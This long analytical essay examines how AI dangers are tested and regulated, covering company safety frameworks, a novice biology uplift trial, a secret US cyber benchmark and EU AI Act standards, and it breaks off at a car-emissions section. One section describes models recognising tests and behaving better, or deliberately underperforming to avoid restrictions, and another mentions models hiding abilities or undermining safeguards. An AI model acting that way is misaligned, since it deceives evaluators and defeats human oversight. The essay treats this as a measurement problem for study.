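Anthropic published the first company framework for such tests in September 2023. OpenAI followed that December, and Google DeepMind in May 2024. Under these frameworks, a company names a danger, such as biological weapons, cyberattacks or automated AI research, which could advance AI faster than safeguards can keep up. It sets a threshold, the level of ability that would make the danger serious, and tests new models against it. If a model reaches the threshold, the company adds safeguards, such as filters that block dangerous answers or tighter security against theft of the model.

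Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, a model reaches the "High" threshold for biology if it could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training to create a known biological threat. Companies can't test this directly, because that would mean letting a novice try to create one. They use written questions about laboratory work, simulated tasks and expert opinion, then judge whether the results show that the model has reached the threshold.

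Such judgements become difficult once models do well on the tests. In May 2025 Anthropic could no longer rule out that Claude Opus 4 had reached the company's threshold for weapons, so it put stricter safeguards on the model as a precaution, without establishing that the model had reached it. The decision suggests that written tests are most informative while models fail them. A low score is fairly good evidence that a model can't help much, but a high score may only mean that the model is good at written tests.

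OpenAI's framework is unusually explicit about how measurement affects which dangers the company tracks. The company tracks a risk only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either sudden or impossible to undo. Other dangers, such as a model hiding its abilities or undermining its safeguards, go on a separate list for further research. Requiring risks to be measurable makes sense, because a threshold that nobody can test would be of little use. But it means that whether a danger makes the main list depends partly on whether somebody has found a way to measure it.

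### Ability, inclination and effect

To test a capability, a researcher can give a model a task with a checkable result, such as finding a flaw planted in a computer program. One success proves that the model can do the task, but a failure is weaker evidence that it can't, since the model might have succeeded with clearer instructions or more computing time. Testers therefore work hard to draw out a model's best performance.

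Propensity, meaning what a model tends to do, is harder to test because it depends on how often a behaviour occurs across all the situations in which people use the model. Suppose a model does something seriously harmful once in every million conversations. A test of 10,000 conversations has about a 99% chance of finding nothing. If people have 100 million conversations with the model, the harmful behaviour will occur in about 100 of them. A tester would need about three million realistic conversations for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

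Effects after release are even harder to measure. Developers can see conversations with the model but usually not what people do afterwards, which attackers have good reason to hide. In 2026 the US standards agency, NIST, found that monitoring of AI systems after release lags behind testing before it. Developers have a practical reason to prioritize testing, since it can inform the decision to release a model. But only monitoring can show whether the tests predicted what happened after release.

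### Biology on paper and in the laboratory

The best evidence on how well a written test predicts real danger comes from biology. On the Virology Capabilities Test (Götting et al., 2025), expert virologists correctly answered about 22% of the questions in their own areas, while OpenAI's o3 model scored about 44%. The questions are about practical laboratory problems, so a reader might conclude that a novice with such a model would do at least as well as an expert.

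*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested this idea with 153 people who had little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone on tasks that model building a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers gave them goals and a fully equipped laboratory, but no instructions beyond safety training and a session on using AI. Everyone could use the internet, but only a randomly chosen half could use AI, which included the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI with the safety filters switched off.

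Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The models often gave wrong genetic sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model.

With only nine successes in total, the trial could not have detected a moderate effect, so this result does not show that the models were useless. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio between the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI might have cut the chance of success to about a quarter or more than doubled it. A larger share of the people with AI completed 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, and 69% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% of the others. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks in a statistical model after the trial, they estimated that AI makes success on a typical task about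 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

The written test measured knowledge, while the trial came closer to the target property by measuring what beginners could do with that knowledge. The trial was still a proxy, because a real attacker might have training, accomplices and more than eight weeks. The models have also improved greatly since mid-2025, and people have had more practice using them.

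The trial's main drawback as a safety test is that it is slow. A company can run a written test in a day, whereas Hong and colleagues published their results about six months after the last session, when newer models were already on the market. A company deciding on a release in the meantime would have had only the quicker tests to rely on. Those tests probably overstated the danger from novices, which is a safer error than the smoking machine's understatement of the danger from cigarettes.

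### When a model recognises the test

Models can also distort a test by behaving differently when they recognise it. A question may look artificial, or mention a company or a file that is too conveniently placed. If the model picks up on such clues, its answers may not show how it behaves with users.

Suppose a model misbehaves in 4% of the situations it takes to be real and in none that it recognises as tests. If it recognises three-quarters of the tests, the measured rate will be 1% instead of 4%. The same problem can affect capability tests, because a model could do worse on purpose when a high score would lead to restrictions.

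Some models write out their reasoning, and testers can search it for remarks about being tested. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance issued in July 2026 by NAAIMES, an international network of government institutes, warns that the absence of such remarks does not rule out that the model recognized the test, and that measuring unspoken recognition is still an open research problem.

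### From company policies to rules

The main categories of the first company framework were written into law within two years. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but companies that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The US federal government completed a voluntary testing framework in August 2026.

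| Danger | OpenAI's framework (2025) | EU Code of Practice | California's SB 53 | US federal framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Cyberattacks | Yes | Yes | Only by a model acting without meaningful human oversight | Yes |
| Automated AI research | Yes | As a contributor to other risks | No | No |
| Loss of control over a model | Only partly | Yes | Yes | No |
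| Large-scale manipulation | No | Yes | No | No |

OpenAI's first framework did track persuasion, but the company dropped that category in 2025 and now handles persuasion through its usage rules. The EU Code is the broadest of the four. It requires companies to look for other serious risks, including risks to fundamental rights, and to consider a model's propensities as well as its capabilities. NAAIMES notes that the Code also requires companies to show that their model evaluations are valid both within the test and outside it. Hong and colleagues' trial suggests that validity outside the test will be hard to show.

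SB 53 counts a risk as catastrophic only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. A thousand separate frauds costing $2 million each would do more damage in total but would not count. Developers must also report serious safety incidents to the state, so the law covers more than laboratory tests. But each developer sets its own thresholds for dangerous capabilities, so two companies could comply with the law while using very different ones.

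Governments had feared biological weapons and cyberattacks long before any AI company did, which explains some of the spread of these categories more simply than path dependence, with lawmakers copying what the companies had written first. The companies' influence is easier to see in the procedure. SB 53 and the Code both build on the idea that a developer writes a framework, sets thresholds and tests its own models against them.

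None of the four lists has a separate threshold for harm that builds up slowly, such as emotional dependence on a chatbot. The EU Code's open-ended duty could cover such harm, but a company would have to identify the risk on its own.

### Ngo's four criteria

In 2024 Richard Ngo, a researcher then at OpenAI, worried that people were designing safety evaluations mainly because they felt that something had to be done. In a short essay, *Twitter thread on AI safety evals*, he proposed four criteria and wrote that many proposals failed all of them:

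- Researchers can measure the property with scientific rigour.
- The test gives useful information over a wide range of ability, and not only near one threshold.
- The capability is one that clearly worries people.
- The result would lead to a useful response.

Ngo's example for the third criterion was automated AI research, which he thought would worry only people who already believed that AI might cause a catastrophe. The lists above fit this view. The company framework lists automated AI research as a danger, but SB 53 and the federal framework leave it out, and the EU Code treats it only as a contributor to other risks.

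The first criterion could pull researchers towards whatever is easy to measure, but Ngo's point was that testing a model in isolation often reveals little about its effects on the world, and that it is better to admit this than to present the result as a forecast. By that standard, a written biology test measures knowledge well but the risk of an attack poorly. The second criterion is a problem for every framework built around a threshold, because these frameworks treat a model just below the line the same as one far below it.

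### A secret test for cyberattacks

The federal framework covers only hacking. It is based on Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026. The order directs agencies to develop a classified benchmark of models' "advanced cyber capabilities" and a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The developer of such a model may give the government access to it for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, such as operators of critical infrastructure. The order rules out any mandatory licence.

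Officials completed the framework by the 1 August deadline. On 13 October, Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) noted that it was still unpublished and that outsiders did not know which models it covered. The framework reportedly leaves out open models, which anyone can download, according to Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Such models are the hardest to control after release because the developer cannot take them back.

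There is good reason to keep the questions secret, because a public benchmark of hacking skill could help attackers improve their own systems, and developers could train their models on it. But secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking whether the test measures what it should. The National Security Agency (NSA) consults other officials, but its director decides which models count as covered. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the same person sets the standard and judges models against it, so nobody outside can catch errors. The NSA also ran the Orange Book evaluations, but their criteria were public, and vendors could argue about every clause.

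Some companies know more than others about the unpublished AI review framework. Campus Technology cites reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google reviewed a draft and sent joint comments. The White House reportedly accepted their request to let developers keep running comparison tests during development without government interference. Smaller and open-source developers were mostly absent from the later previews. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that more than 25 organisations from the left and right asked the White House to publish the framework, arguing that secrecy entrenches the biggest laboratories.

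The companies that saw the draft may have seen it only because the test was for their models. They still gain from knowing the rules before their competitors, whatever the officials intended.

A voluntary test can also become hard to refuse. The government buys AI systems, funds research and controls exports, and Campus Technology suggests that this leverage could turn the framework into a de facto industry standard. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points to the opposite risk, that the framework will miss dangerous models if major developers decline to take part or the criteria are too narrow.

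### Authority without agreement

Company-made tests now have much of the standing of formal standards. *AI Evaluation and the Standards Metaphor* (Abdu and Jacobs, 2026) argues that this standing is undeserved. Experts in other industries first agree on a standard and then evaluate products against it, but in AI the evaluations come first and are used in place of the missing standard.

An evaluation involves decisions that are not technical, such as whose safety counts, which harms matter and how much risk is acceptable. Abdu and Jacobs argue that when companies describe their evaluations in the language of standards, these decisions look like neutral measurements. The companies also look like experts on every subject they test, from child safety to elections. And because there is no agreed set of evaluations, a company can choose the ones that suit it.

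The companies' expertise, which is the usual defence of their role, is a good reason to involve them but a weaker reason to let them set the limits. They know their models best, and before release they may be the only people with access to them. ISO's tobacco committee similarly needed the people who owned the smoking machines. But knowing how a model works does not make someone an expert on epidemics, or entitle them to decide what chance of an epidemic the public should accept. The most demanding biology test so far also came from outside the developers, since most of Hong's colleagues work at Active Site, a research organisation in Massachusetts.

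A second defence is that the worst dangers deserve priority. If a model helps to start an epidemic, nobody can undo the damage, whereas courts and regulators already deal with fraud and discrimination. This is a strong argument for putting biological weapons on the list, but it doesn't settle which test to use or who should set the threshold. It also doesn't explain why some severe dangers receive less attention than others. Loss of control over a model could be as disastrous as an epidemic, but researchers have far fewer trusted tests for it.

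The third reply is that outside evaluators now take part, and the essay's account needs updating on this point. In May 2026 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of NIST that tests AI models, signed new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It already had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. According to The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models*, CAISI had run more than 40 evaluations by then, some on unreleased models. NIST (2026) explains that developers often supply versions with reduced or removed safeguards so that evaluators can see what a model can do.

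Outside testing makes it harder for a company to hide a bad result. But the federal benchmark has no more public agreement behind it than the companies' own tests had. A few agencies developed it in secret, and three large developers commented on a draft of the framework around it. Abdu and Jacobs's objection therefore still applies, although the benchmark's authority now comes from the state.

Their account of the companies' motives is less convincing. They quote Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, telling the US Senate that the science of testing AI was "in its infancy", and read this as a case for delaying regulation. But Anthropic now supports mandatory testing, independent evaluation and a government power to block dangerous models, according to 高 (2026), *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？*, a report from the Chinese business news service Yicai.

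The same report describes an OpenAI strategy that fits the essay better. Chris Lehane, who runs the company's global affairs, wants several states to pass similar AI safety laws, so that Congress can later adopt the resulting de facto standard for the whole country. If that happens, the early state laws could set the terms of the national law.

Abdu and Jacobs do not think turning evaluations into formal standards would be enough, because companies can dominate standards committees too. They want the public to help decide what a test is for before anyone writes it.

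### New names for the institutes

Britain founded its AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The government said the new name reflected a focus on serious risks with security implications, such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and that the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, said the institute's work would not change.

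The US AI Safety Institute became CAISI in June 2025. The Commerce Department called the new centre "pro-innovation, pro-science", and Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, complained that others had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation. The department told CAISI to focus on "demonstrable" risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. A risk is easier to demonstrate if a test for it already exists, so this wording favours risks that people can already measure.

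In December 2025 the International Network of AI Safety Institutes became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, or NAAIMES. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributes the change to the group's long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. NIST (2026) wrote that CAISI would use the network to advocate for US interests and "gold-standard measurement science".

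"Measurement" names an activity rather than the goal of safety, so a measurement institute can succeed by producing careful results even if nobody uses them to make a model safer. The new name is arguably more accurate, however, because the institutes test models and in most countries have no power to stop a release.

### What the network has standardised

The network's first guidance document, issued in July 2026, covers automated evaluations, in which a computer marks the answers. It is for outside evaluators who use existing tests. Its advice resembles a test method in the older industries, because it is mostly about how to get a result that others can understand and repeat:

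- Define what the test should measure before running it.
- Use the same scoring rules for every model.
- Check an automatic marker's decisions against those of people.
- Record the model's version and settings, and whether its safeguards were on.
- Report the uncertainty in the result.

The guidance also tells evaluators to use different questions for improving their instructions and for producing the final score. Otherwise they might choose instructions that happen to work on the scored questions and overstate the model's ability. As a rule of thumb, it suggests using 70% to 80% of the questions for tuning and the rest for the final score. A test with 250 questions might then have only 50 left for scoring. If a model answered half of these correctly, the margin of error would be about 14 percentage points either way. NAAIMES also recommends checking whether a test has enough questions.

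The document sets no limits and does not cover how to interpret results, so two institutes could follow it exactly, get the same score and still disagree about whether the model is safe to release. It also excludes tests of propensity, trials like that of Hong and colleagues, attempts to break safeguards, and tests of AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision. The network points evaluators to other publications for some of these and may cover them later.

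The reason NAAIMES gives for starting with automated tests is that new evaluators will probably run them first. It also warns that automation can favour whatever a machine can score, "unintentionally privileging proxy measures over the construct of genuine interest". In the earlier industries, this warning usually came from critics, after a test was already in use.

A warning may not be enough if evaluators have detailed instructions for one kind of test and only scattered advice for the rest. The network's next guidance will pay particular attention to agents, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). Most tests also examine a model alone, while people use it through products that add their own instructions, tools and filters. The Singapore AISI's *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026) argues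 that evaluators need to test these whole systems too. The network's members agree, but UK AISI reports that the field has not settled on how to do it.

### Test results and politics

The British government dropped bias from its institute's list of dangers to study, even though researchers can easily test for it by changing a name or a dialect in a question and comparing the answers. So ease of measurement probably wasn't all that decided which dangers the institutes study. Neither Britain nor the United States cited a test result as the reason for renaming its institute. The American change came after a new president revoked the previous administration's order on AI safety on his first day in office. The Congressional Research Service describes a broader shift under the new administration from AI safety, such as making models respect human values, to AI security, such as defending against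 cyberattacks.

Evidence about what models could do had more influence in 2026. In May, reports emerged that the White House was considering a mandatory review of models before release. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* notes that those reports cited Anthropic's Mythos model as the catalyst. 高 reports that in June the Commerce Department made Anthropic withdraw two models, and OpenAI limited the first release of one of its own to partners that officials had approved. The administration had promised to deregulate AI, but it was now restricting individual products because of their capabilities.

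Politics still shaped the form of the test. Trump was due to sign a draft of the order on 21 May but rejected it hours beforehand, reportedly after his former AI adviser David Sacks raised concerns. The version he signed in June was weaker, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). Stanciuc (2026) points out in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* that the framework arrived weeks after AI agents broke into real companies. Those break-ins probably do not explain its timing, because the June order had already set the deadline.

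The choice of hacking for the first federal benchmark is harder to explain. Hacking is easy to test, since a computer can check whether an attack worked. It was also the danger that had most recently alarmed officials. Written biology tests are just as easy to run, yet the order does not mention biology, which suggests that officials' alarm mattered more than ease of testing.

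## The European Union's AI standards: who writes them and what they can test

The EU's AI Act became law in August 2024. Apart from its bans, its strictest rules apply to "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants, marks exams or helps judges. People want to know that these systems will not injure anyone or violate anyone's rights. The Act requires the systems to be accurate, robust and open to human oversight, but it does not specify how accurate they must be or how to measure accuracy. Two private bodies, CEN and CENELEC, are supposed to supply those details.

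### From a law to a committee

Since 1985, EU legislators have often written only the "essential requirements" for a product and left the technical detail to harmonised standards. In May 2023, before the AI Act had passed, the European Commission asked CEN and CENELEC for standards on ten subjects, including risk management, human oversight, accuracy and robustness. In June 2025 it updated the request to match the final law.

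Joint Technical Committee 21 (JTC 21), which CEN and CENELEC set up in June 2021, is responsible for the standards. Experts draft a standard in working groups, the public can comment on it, and national standards bodies vote. The Commission then reviews the text and, if satisfied, cites it in the EU's Official Journal. Companies that follow the standard get a presumption of conformity only after this citation, and only for the requirements the standard covers.

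The presumption is valuable because most providers of high-risk systems assess their own compliance. For some biometric systems, such as facial recognition, following the standards also lets a company skip the outside assessment it would otherwise need. *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, a 2025 letter from the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, notes that in practice following a harmonised standard "can be the only way" to show compliance.

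Earlier harmonised standards dealt with matters such as whether a toy catches fire. The AI Act is the first law to use them for fundamental rights, including privacy and freedom from discrimination.

### Who sits on JTC 21

CEN and CENELEC do not publish the committee's membership. The best-known count comes from Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bias baked in* (January 2025). The group, which campaigns against corporate influence in Brussels, counted 143 people who mentioned JTC 21 on LinkedIn or whom other sources described as members. Of these, 54 represented corporations and 24 consultancies, together 55% of the total. Another 23 (16%) came from universities and think tanks, and 13 (9%) from civil society.

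The count is incomplete, as the group acknowledges. The European Commission's *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) put the number of registered experts at more than 200. If there were exactly 200, the count missed 57 of them, and the share from companies and consultancies could be anywhere between 39% and 68%. Consultants may also be keener than civil servants to mention their membership online, though Corporate Europe Observatory sees no reason to expect such a bias.

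In the same response, the Commission accepted that industry still supplied most participants and called this a "functional feature" of highly technical standards. A year later, it told the Ombudsman that civil society, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the experts, according to a questionnaire that a JTC 21 group launched in March 2025. The membership may have changed, or the "independents" may include consultants whom Corporate Europe Observatory counted with industry. The Commission gave no response rate and said it held no official statistics. Only registered users can open the platform that holds the results, so outsiders cannot resolve the discrepancy.

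In a statement attached to the Commission's reply, CEN and CENELEC stressed that they had done more than usual to inform the public about this committee. They cited a website, a LinkedIn group and a newsletter on inclusiveness with about 500 subscribers.

Even a complete headcount would be a poor guide to who writes the standards. An officer on one national AI committee told Corporate Europe Observatory that about twenty people followed the work and at most five wrote anything. Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a longtime participant in standard-setting, said that drafting often begins with an open call for contributions. A company that already has an internal policy can submit it and shape the draft that everyone else works from. The closer the standard stays to that policy, the less the company has to spend to comply.

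Large companies can also take part through several countries at once, because they may join the national standards body wherever they have a branch. One anonymous expert recalled people from seven countries voicing similar opinions, which looked like consensus until it emerged that they all had the same line manager. In the three national AI committees that Corporate Europe Observatory examined, industry's share was 56% in France, 50% in the United Kingdom and 58% in the Netherlands, according to Kroet's *Big tech too influential over AI standards, warns report*.

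A campaign group chose these interviewees, and several spoke anonymously. But Sebastian Hallensleben, then chair of JTC 21, said on the record that large corporations typically have more resources than non-profit participants, even when the non-profits "mobilise everything they can".

### What it costs to take part

A small company or charity that wants to join must usually pay a membership fee to its national body and cover its experts' travel and hotels. Reading the texts can also cost money. The German edition of one CEN-CENELEC draft sells for €149.80 or more. An expert from a non-profit told Corporate Europe Observatory that it had taken nine months to get access to documents. Natalia Giorgi of the European Trade Union Confederation said that gathering her members' comments while attending meetings was a full-time job.

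The EU funds four organisations to represent groups that would otherwise be absent from standard-setting. According to the European Commission, Small Business Standards receives an average of €1.65 million a year, the consumer body ANEC €1.37 million, the environmental coalition ECOS €833,000 and the trade union confederation €366,000. This money must cover their work on standards of every kind, and ECOS mostly just monitors the work on AI. The four can argue in meetings but cannot vote on the final text, and they have no automatic right to attend the international committees where some of the drafts begin.

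However, they have more influence than their numbers suggest. Small Business Standards leads the working group responsible for risk management, quality management and conformity assessment, which are among the most important subjects in the Commission's request. ANEC has experts in every working group. Some civil society participants told Corporate Europe Observatory that they were making a positive difference. Camille Dornier, who had followed the committee for the consumer organisation BEUC, thought only the votes would show whether the wider participation had any effect.

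### The Ombudsman's inquiry

In July 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho. It wanted the experts' affiliations and meeting minutes made public, and consultants to name their clients. Anjinho opened an inquiry in September. The Commission had told the group that it was not responsible for what CEN and CENELEC produced or how they produced it. Anjinho found this hard to reconcile with rulings by the EU's Court of Justice, which held in 2016 that the Commission must subject such work to "detailed monitoring", and in 2024 that harmonised standards are part of EU law.

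The Commission replied in February 2026 that it did monitor the work. Seven of its officials were registered as non-voting observers on JTC 21. In February 2025, about a dozen officials had reviewed all the drafts and found several problems, including the level of detail in the technical requirements.

The Commission defended the secrecy of drafts and minutes by arguing that a draft has no legal effect until the Official Journal cites it, so the public's right to see the law does not cover them. It also argued that publishing them would harm CEN and CENELEC commercially. The Commission opposed applying the conflict-of-interest rules for its own expert groups to JTC 21, because they would exclude companies that build AI systems.

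Discussions of a standard are confidential while it can still change, and the public's right of free access, which the Court spelled out in its 2026 cigarette judgment, applies to standards already in EU law. The public comment period partly makes up for this, but a reader of the draft still cannot tell which companies proposed which clauses.

In April 2026 the European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (2026) said that the Commission had clarified its role but described transparency as unresolved. Anjinho closed the case on 25 November. The European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026) reports that she found no maladministration. She concluded that the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable and that it reviews the substance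 of standards before approving them. She also encouraged the Commission to press those bodies for more openness and made several suggestions. The Ombudsman has no power over CEN and CENELEC, so her decision does not require them to publish anything.

### Accuracy as a number, rights as a procedure

The Commission reviews draft standards against a checklist, under which tests should be reproducible and a standard should leave no room for arbitrary choices. Its requirements should concern the product's design and properties, not the company's competence or resources. Accuracy fits these criteria much better than respect for fundamental rights does.

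Under Article 15 of the AI Act, a high-risk system must have an "appropriate" level of accuracy, and its instructions must state the level and how the company measured it. Suppose a system examines 1,000 medical scans, 10 of which show cancer. If it reports no cancer in any of them, it is right 99% of the time but misses every cancer. The company therefore needs a better metric, such as the share of cancers found. With the metric and the scans fixed, another laboratory could repeat the test and get the same number, but someone still has to decide whether finding nine cancers out of ten is "appropriate".

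Robustness raises the same difficulty. The draft international standard on statistical testing does not specify how large a change a network must withstand, so a company may have a way to test robustness but no threshold for passing.

Article 9 requires a risk management system that covers fundamental rights as well as health and safety. The company must identify foreseeable risks, estimate them, reduce them and judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. It must repeat this throughout the AI system's life, and test the AI system against metrics and thresholds it has defined in advance.

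Some aspects of discrimination can be measured. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for jobs that require a licence, which 60 of the men and 30 of the women have. A screening system that makes no mistakes selects 60 men and 30 women, so a man is twice as likely as a woman to get through. A system that selects 45 of each treats the two groups equally by that measure, but must reject 15 men who have the licence and accept 15 women who don't. Anyone can check these figures, but which system is fair depends on the job, why fewer women have the licence, and the law. Privacy and the right to a fair hearing are even harder to express as numbers.

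The first finished standard, EN 18286, deals with the company's procedures. According to CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026), it specifies how providers of AI systems in any sector should define, implement and maintain a quality management system. Under Article 17 of the Act, such a system consists of written policies and procedures for matters such as design, testing, data, incident reports and record-keeping, and it includes the risk management required by Article 9. In CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026), ANEC, which helped develop the standard, welcomes the translation of legal requirements into "practical processes which can be verified".

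| | Accuracy | Risk to fundamental rights |
|---|---|---|
| What the Act requires | An appropriate level | A remaining risk judged acceptable |
| What the company produces | A score and the metric behind it | A record of the risks, the measures taken and the reasons for accepting what remains |
| What an outsider can check | Whether the same test gives the same score | Whether the company followed its procedure |
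| Who sets the limit | The company, unless a later standard does | The company, unless a later standard does |

An auditor can verify that a company has a procedure for finding discrimination, follows it and keeps the records, and still not know whether the system discriminates. Hallensleben acknowledged to Corporate Europe Observatory that a focus on process "tends to make enforcement of an outcome harder". Shrishak said more bluntly that a company could meet every requirement while the harm remained. The design documents that vendors wrote for Orange Book evaluators had a similar weakness.

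A procedure has advantages over a single metric, though. A measure of fairness that suits hiring may be wrong for marking exams, and developers would soon tune their systems to whichever metric was chosen. A company required to look for risks should also consider harms that nobody listed in advance, which a refusal benchmark with 12 fixed categories cannot cover. The weakness is that the same company looks for the risk, estimates it and decides whether it is acceptable. JTC 21 is still working on separate standards for risk management and bias, which could add metrics or limits.

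The Commission wanted requirements on products, but EN 18286 covers a company's quality management system because the Act itself requires one. A company that follows the standard is presumed to meet the Act's quality management requirement, but its AI system is not presumed to be accurate or fair. A customer could easily miss this distinction, as happened with Windows NT's C2 rating.

### The definition of risk that the Commission rejected

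JTC 21 could have adopted an existing international standard, ISO/IEC 42001, instead of writing EN 18286. ISO/IEC 42001 was published in December 2023 and also covers the management of AI. An expert who sat on both the European and the international committee said that large American companies pushed for Europe to use it. A Microsoft employee had edited ISO/IEC 42001 and also became the editor of the European project.

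In the AI Act, risk concerns people's health, safety and fundamental rights, but in ISO/IEC 42001 it concerns the organisation. Corporate Europe Observatory says the international definition would have let companies weigh harm to people's rights against "opportunity and profit". The expert on both committees said nobody had challenged the definition internationally until it came up in the context of a law.

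The Commission ruled ISO/IEC 42001 unsuitable for the Act's quality management requirements. JTC 21 then went through it line by line and changed only the parts that did not match the law. The dispute delayed the start of this work by more than a year.

This is the clearest case in the European process of an early document almost determining what safety would mean. It is partly evidence against lock-in, because a public authority noticed the problem and stopped it before any law depended on the definition. Other international texts may have had more influence on the European standards. In its autumn 2024 progress chart, JTC 21 rated more than a third of its planned standards as highly or very highly similar to international ones. This similarity is not necessarily a fault, since European experts helped write some of the international standards.

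### Should the Commission write the rules itself?

Article 41 of the Act lets the Commission issue "common specifications" if the standards are late or inadequate. These are the Commission's own technical rules, and they also carry a presumption of conformity. The main argument for issuing them is that how much discrimination to tolerate is a political decision. Giorgi accepts that standards bodies are useful for technical details but thinks that private organisations should not make decisions about fundamental rights. The Commission answers to an elected parliament, and citizens have a legal right to request its documents.

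The Commission prefers to leave the drafting to JTC 21. It argues that turning legal requirements into specifications takes technical expertise from industry, and that companies are the main users of the resulting standards. In February 2026 it was not planning any common specifications, but it would reconsider if it judged the finished standards inadequate.

As with frontier models, companies' expertise does not entitle them to decide which errors the public must accept. The Commission could in principle set limits on those errors itself and leave the methods to engineers. But it would then have to defend a figure for acceptable harm in public, which it can avoid by requiring a procedure instead.

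Speed is a weaker argument for relying on industry. Jan Ellsberger, who chairs ETSI, a third European standards body, told Kroet's news outlet that standards arrive faster when industry is more committed. But JTC 21 had many industry experts and still missed its deadlines. Some of Corporate Europe Observatory's interviewees suspected that large companies were slowing the work on purpose to keep it at the international level, but they offered no proof. Drafting the first standards of this kind would have been slow in any case.

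### Late standards and postponed duties

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May 2023 | The Commission requests standards by April 2025 |
| June 2025 | With that deadline missed, the Commission extends it to August 2025, which CEN and CENELEC also miss |
| October 2025 | CEN and CENELEC decide to speed up the drafting |
| July 2026 | The EU postpones the high-risk rules, and CEN and CENELEC publish EN 18286 |
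| October 2026 | The Commission cites EN 18286 in the Official Journal |
| December 2027 | The rules take effect for high-risk uses such as hiring and education |
| August 2028 | The rules take effect for high-risk AI in products that other EU safety laws cover |

The October 2025 decision allowed small groups of experts to finish the most delayed drafts. It also allowed CEN and CENELEC to publish a standard as soon as the national bodies approved it at the public comment stage, without the usual second vote. Skipping that vote saves months but removes the national bodies' last chance to reject changes made in response to comments.

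The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, then delayed the start of the high-risk rules from August 2026 to December 2027 for most uses, and from August 2027 to August 2028 for AI in regulated products. One reason was the lack of standards. EN 18286 began to confer its presumption on 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert. The other standards the Commission had requested were still in development that month, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its researchers keep up to date.

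The delay has probably reduced the risk of locking poor technical tests into law. Standards delivered on time, in April 2025, would have reflected the AI systems and test methods of 2023 and 2024. The EU has not yet fixed a set of numbers for AI in law the way the United States did with its 1971 exposure limits.

Waiting also has drawbacks. Without a standard, each company must decide for itself what "appropriate" accuracy means, which is easier for a firm with a large legal department than for a small one. Meanwhile, companies may build their processes around whatever is available, including ISO/IEC 42001, which the Commission rejected. For general-purpose models, the Commission has not even requested harmonised standards and instead points developers to the Code of Practice, which gives no presumption of conformity. Until the rules apply, authorities also cannot compare companies' compliance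 records with the harm their systems cause.

The risk of lock-in is now greatest for the management procedure, because it came first. The main high-risk rules do not apply for more than a year, which gives companies time to write their procedures, train staff and hire auditors according to EN 18286. The staff and auditors could become like the typists who had learned QWERTY. If a later standard measured harm directly, companies would have to add it to a system they had already paid for, and would have a reason to argue that their existing procedures were enough.

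The EU has a remedy for inadequate standards that American workplace regulators lacked. Any member state or the European Parliament can formally object to a standard that does not fully meet the law's requirements, and the Commission can then restrict or withdraw the standard's citation. But an objector would need evidence that companies following the standard were still violating people's rights, and EN 18286 mainly gives auditors evidence about procedures.

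EN 18286 appeared 38 months after the Commission's first request. Work on the separate robustness standard began in August 2026. If it took as long, the standard would be ready in October 2029, more than a year after the last high-risk rules take effect. The faster drafting procedure should shorten the wait.

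## Replacing a poor measure: car emissions and the proposals for AI

Europe has replaced at least one badly flawed test in its law. Until 2017, carmakers measured fuel use and exhaust pollution on a laboratory driving cycle that dated largely from 1970. By 2015 the cycle had become a poor guide to running costs, which mattered to drivers, and to air pollution and carbon dioxide (CO2) emissions, which governments wanted to reduce. Several proposals for AI testing resemble steps that regulators have since taken with cars, so the emissions case offers some evidence on how well those proposals might work.

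### Twenty minutes on rollers

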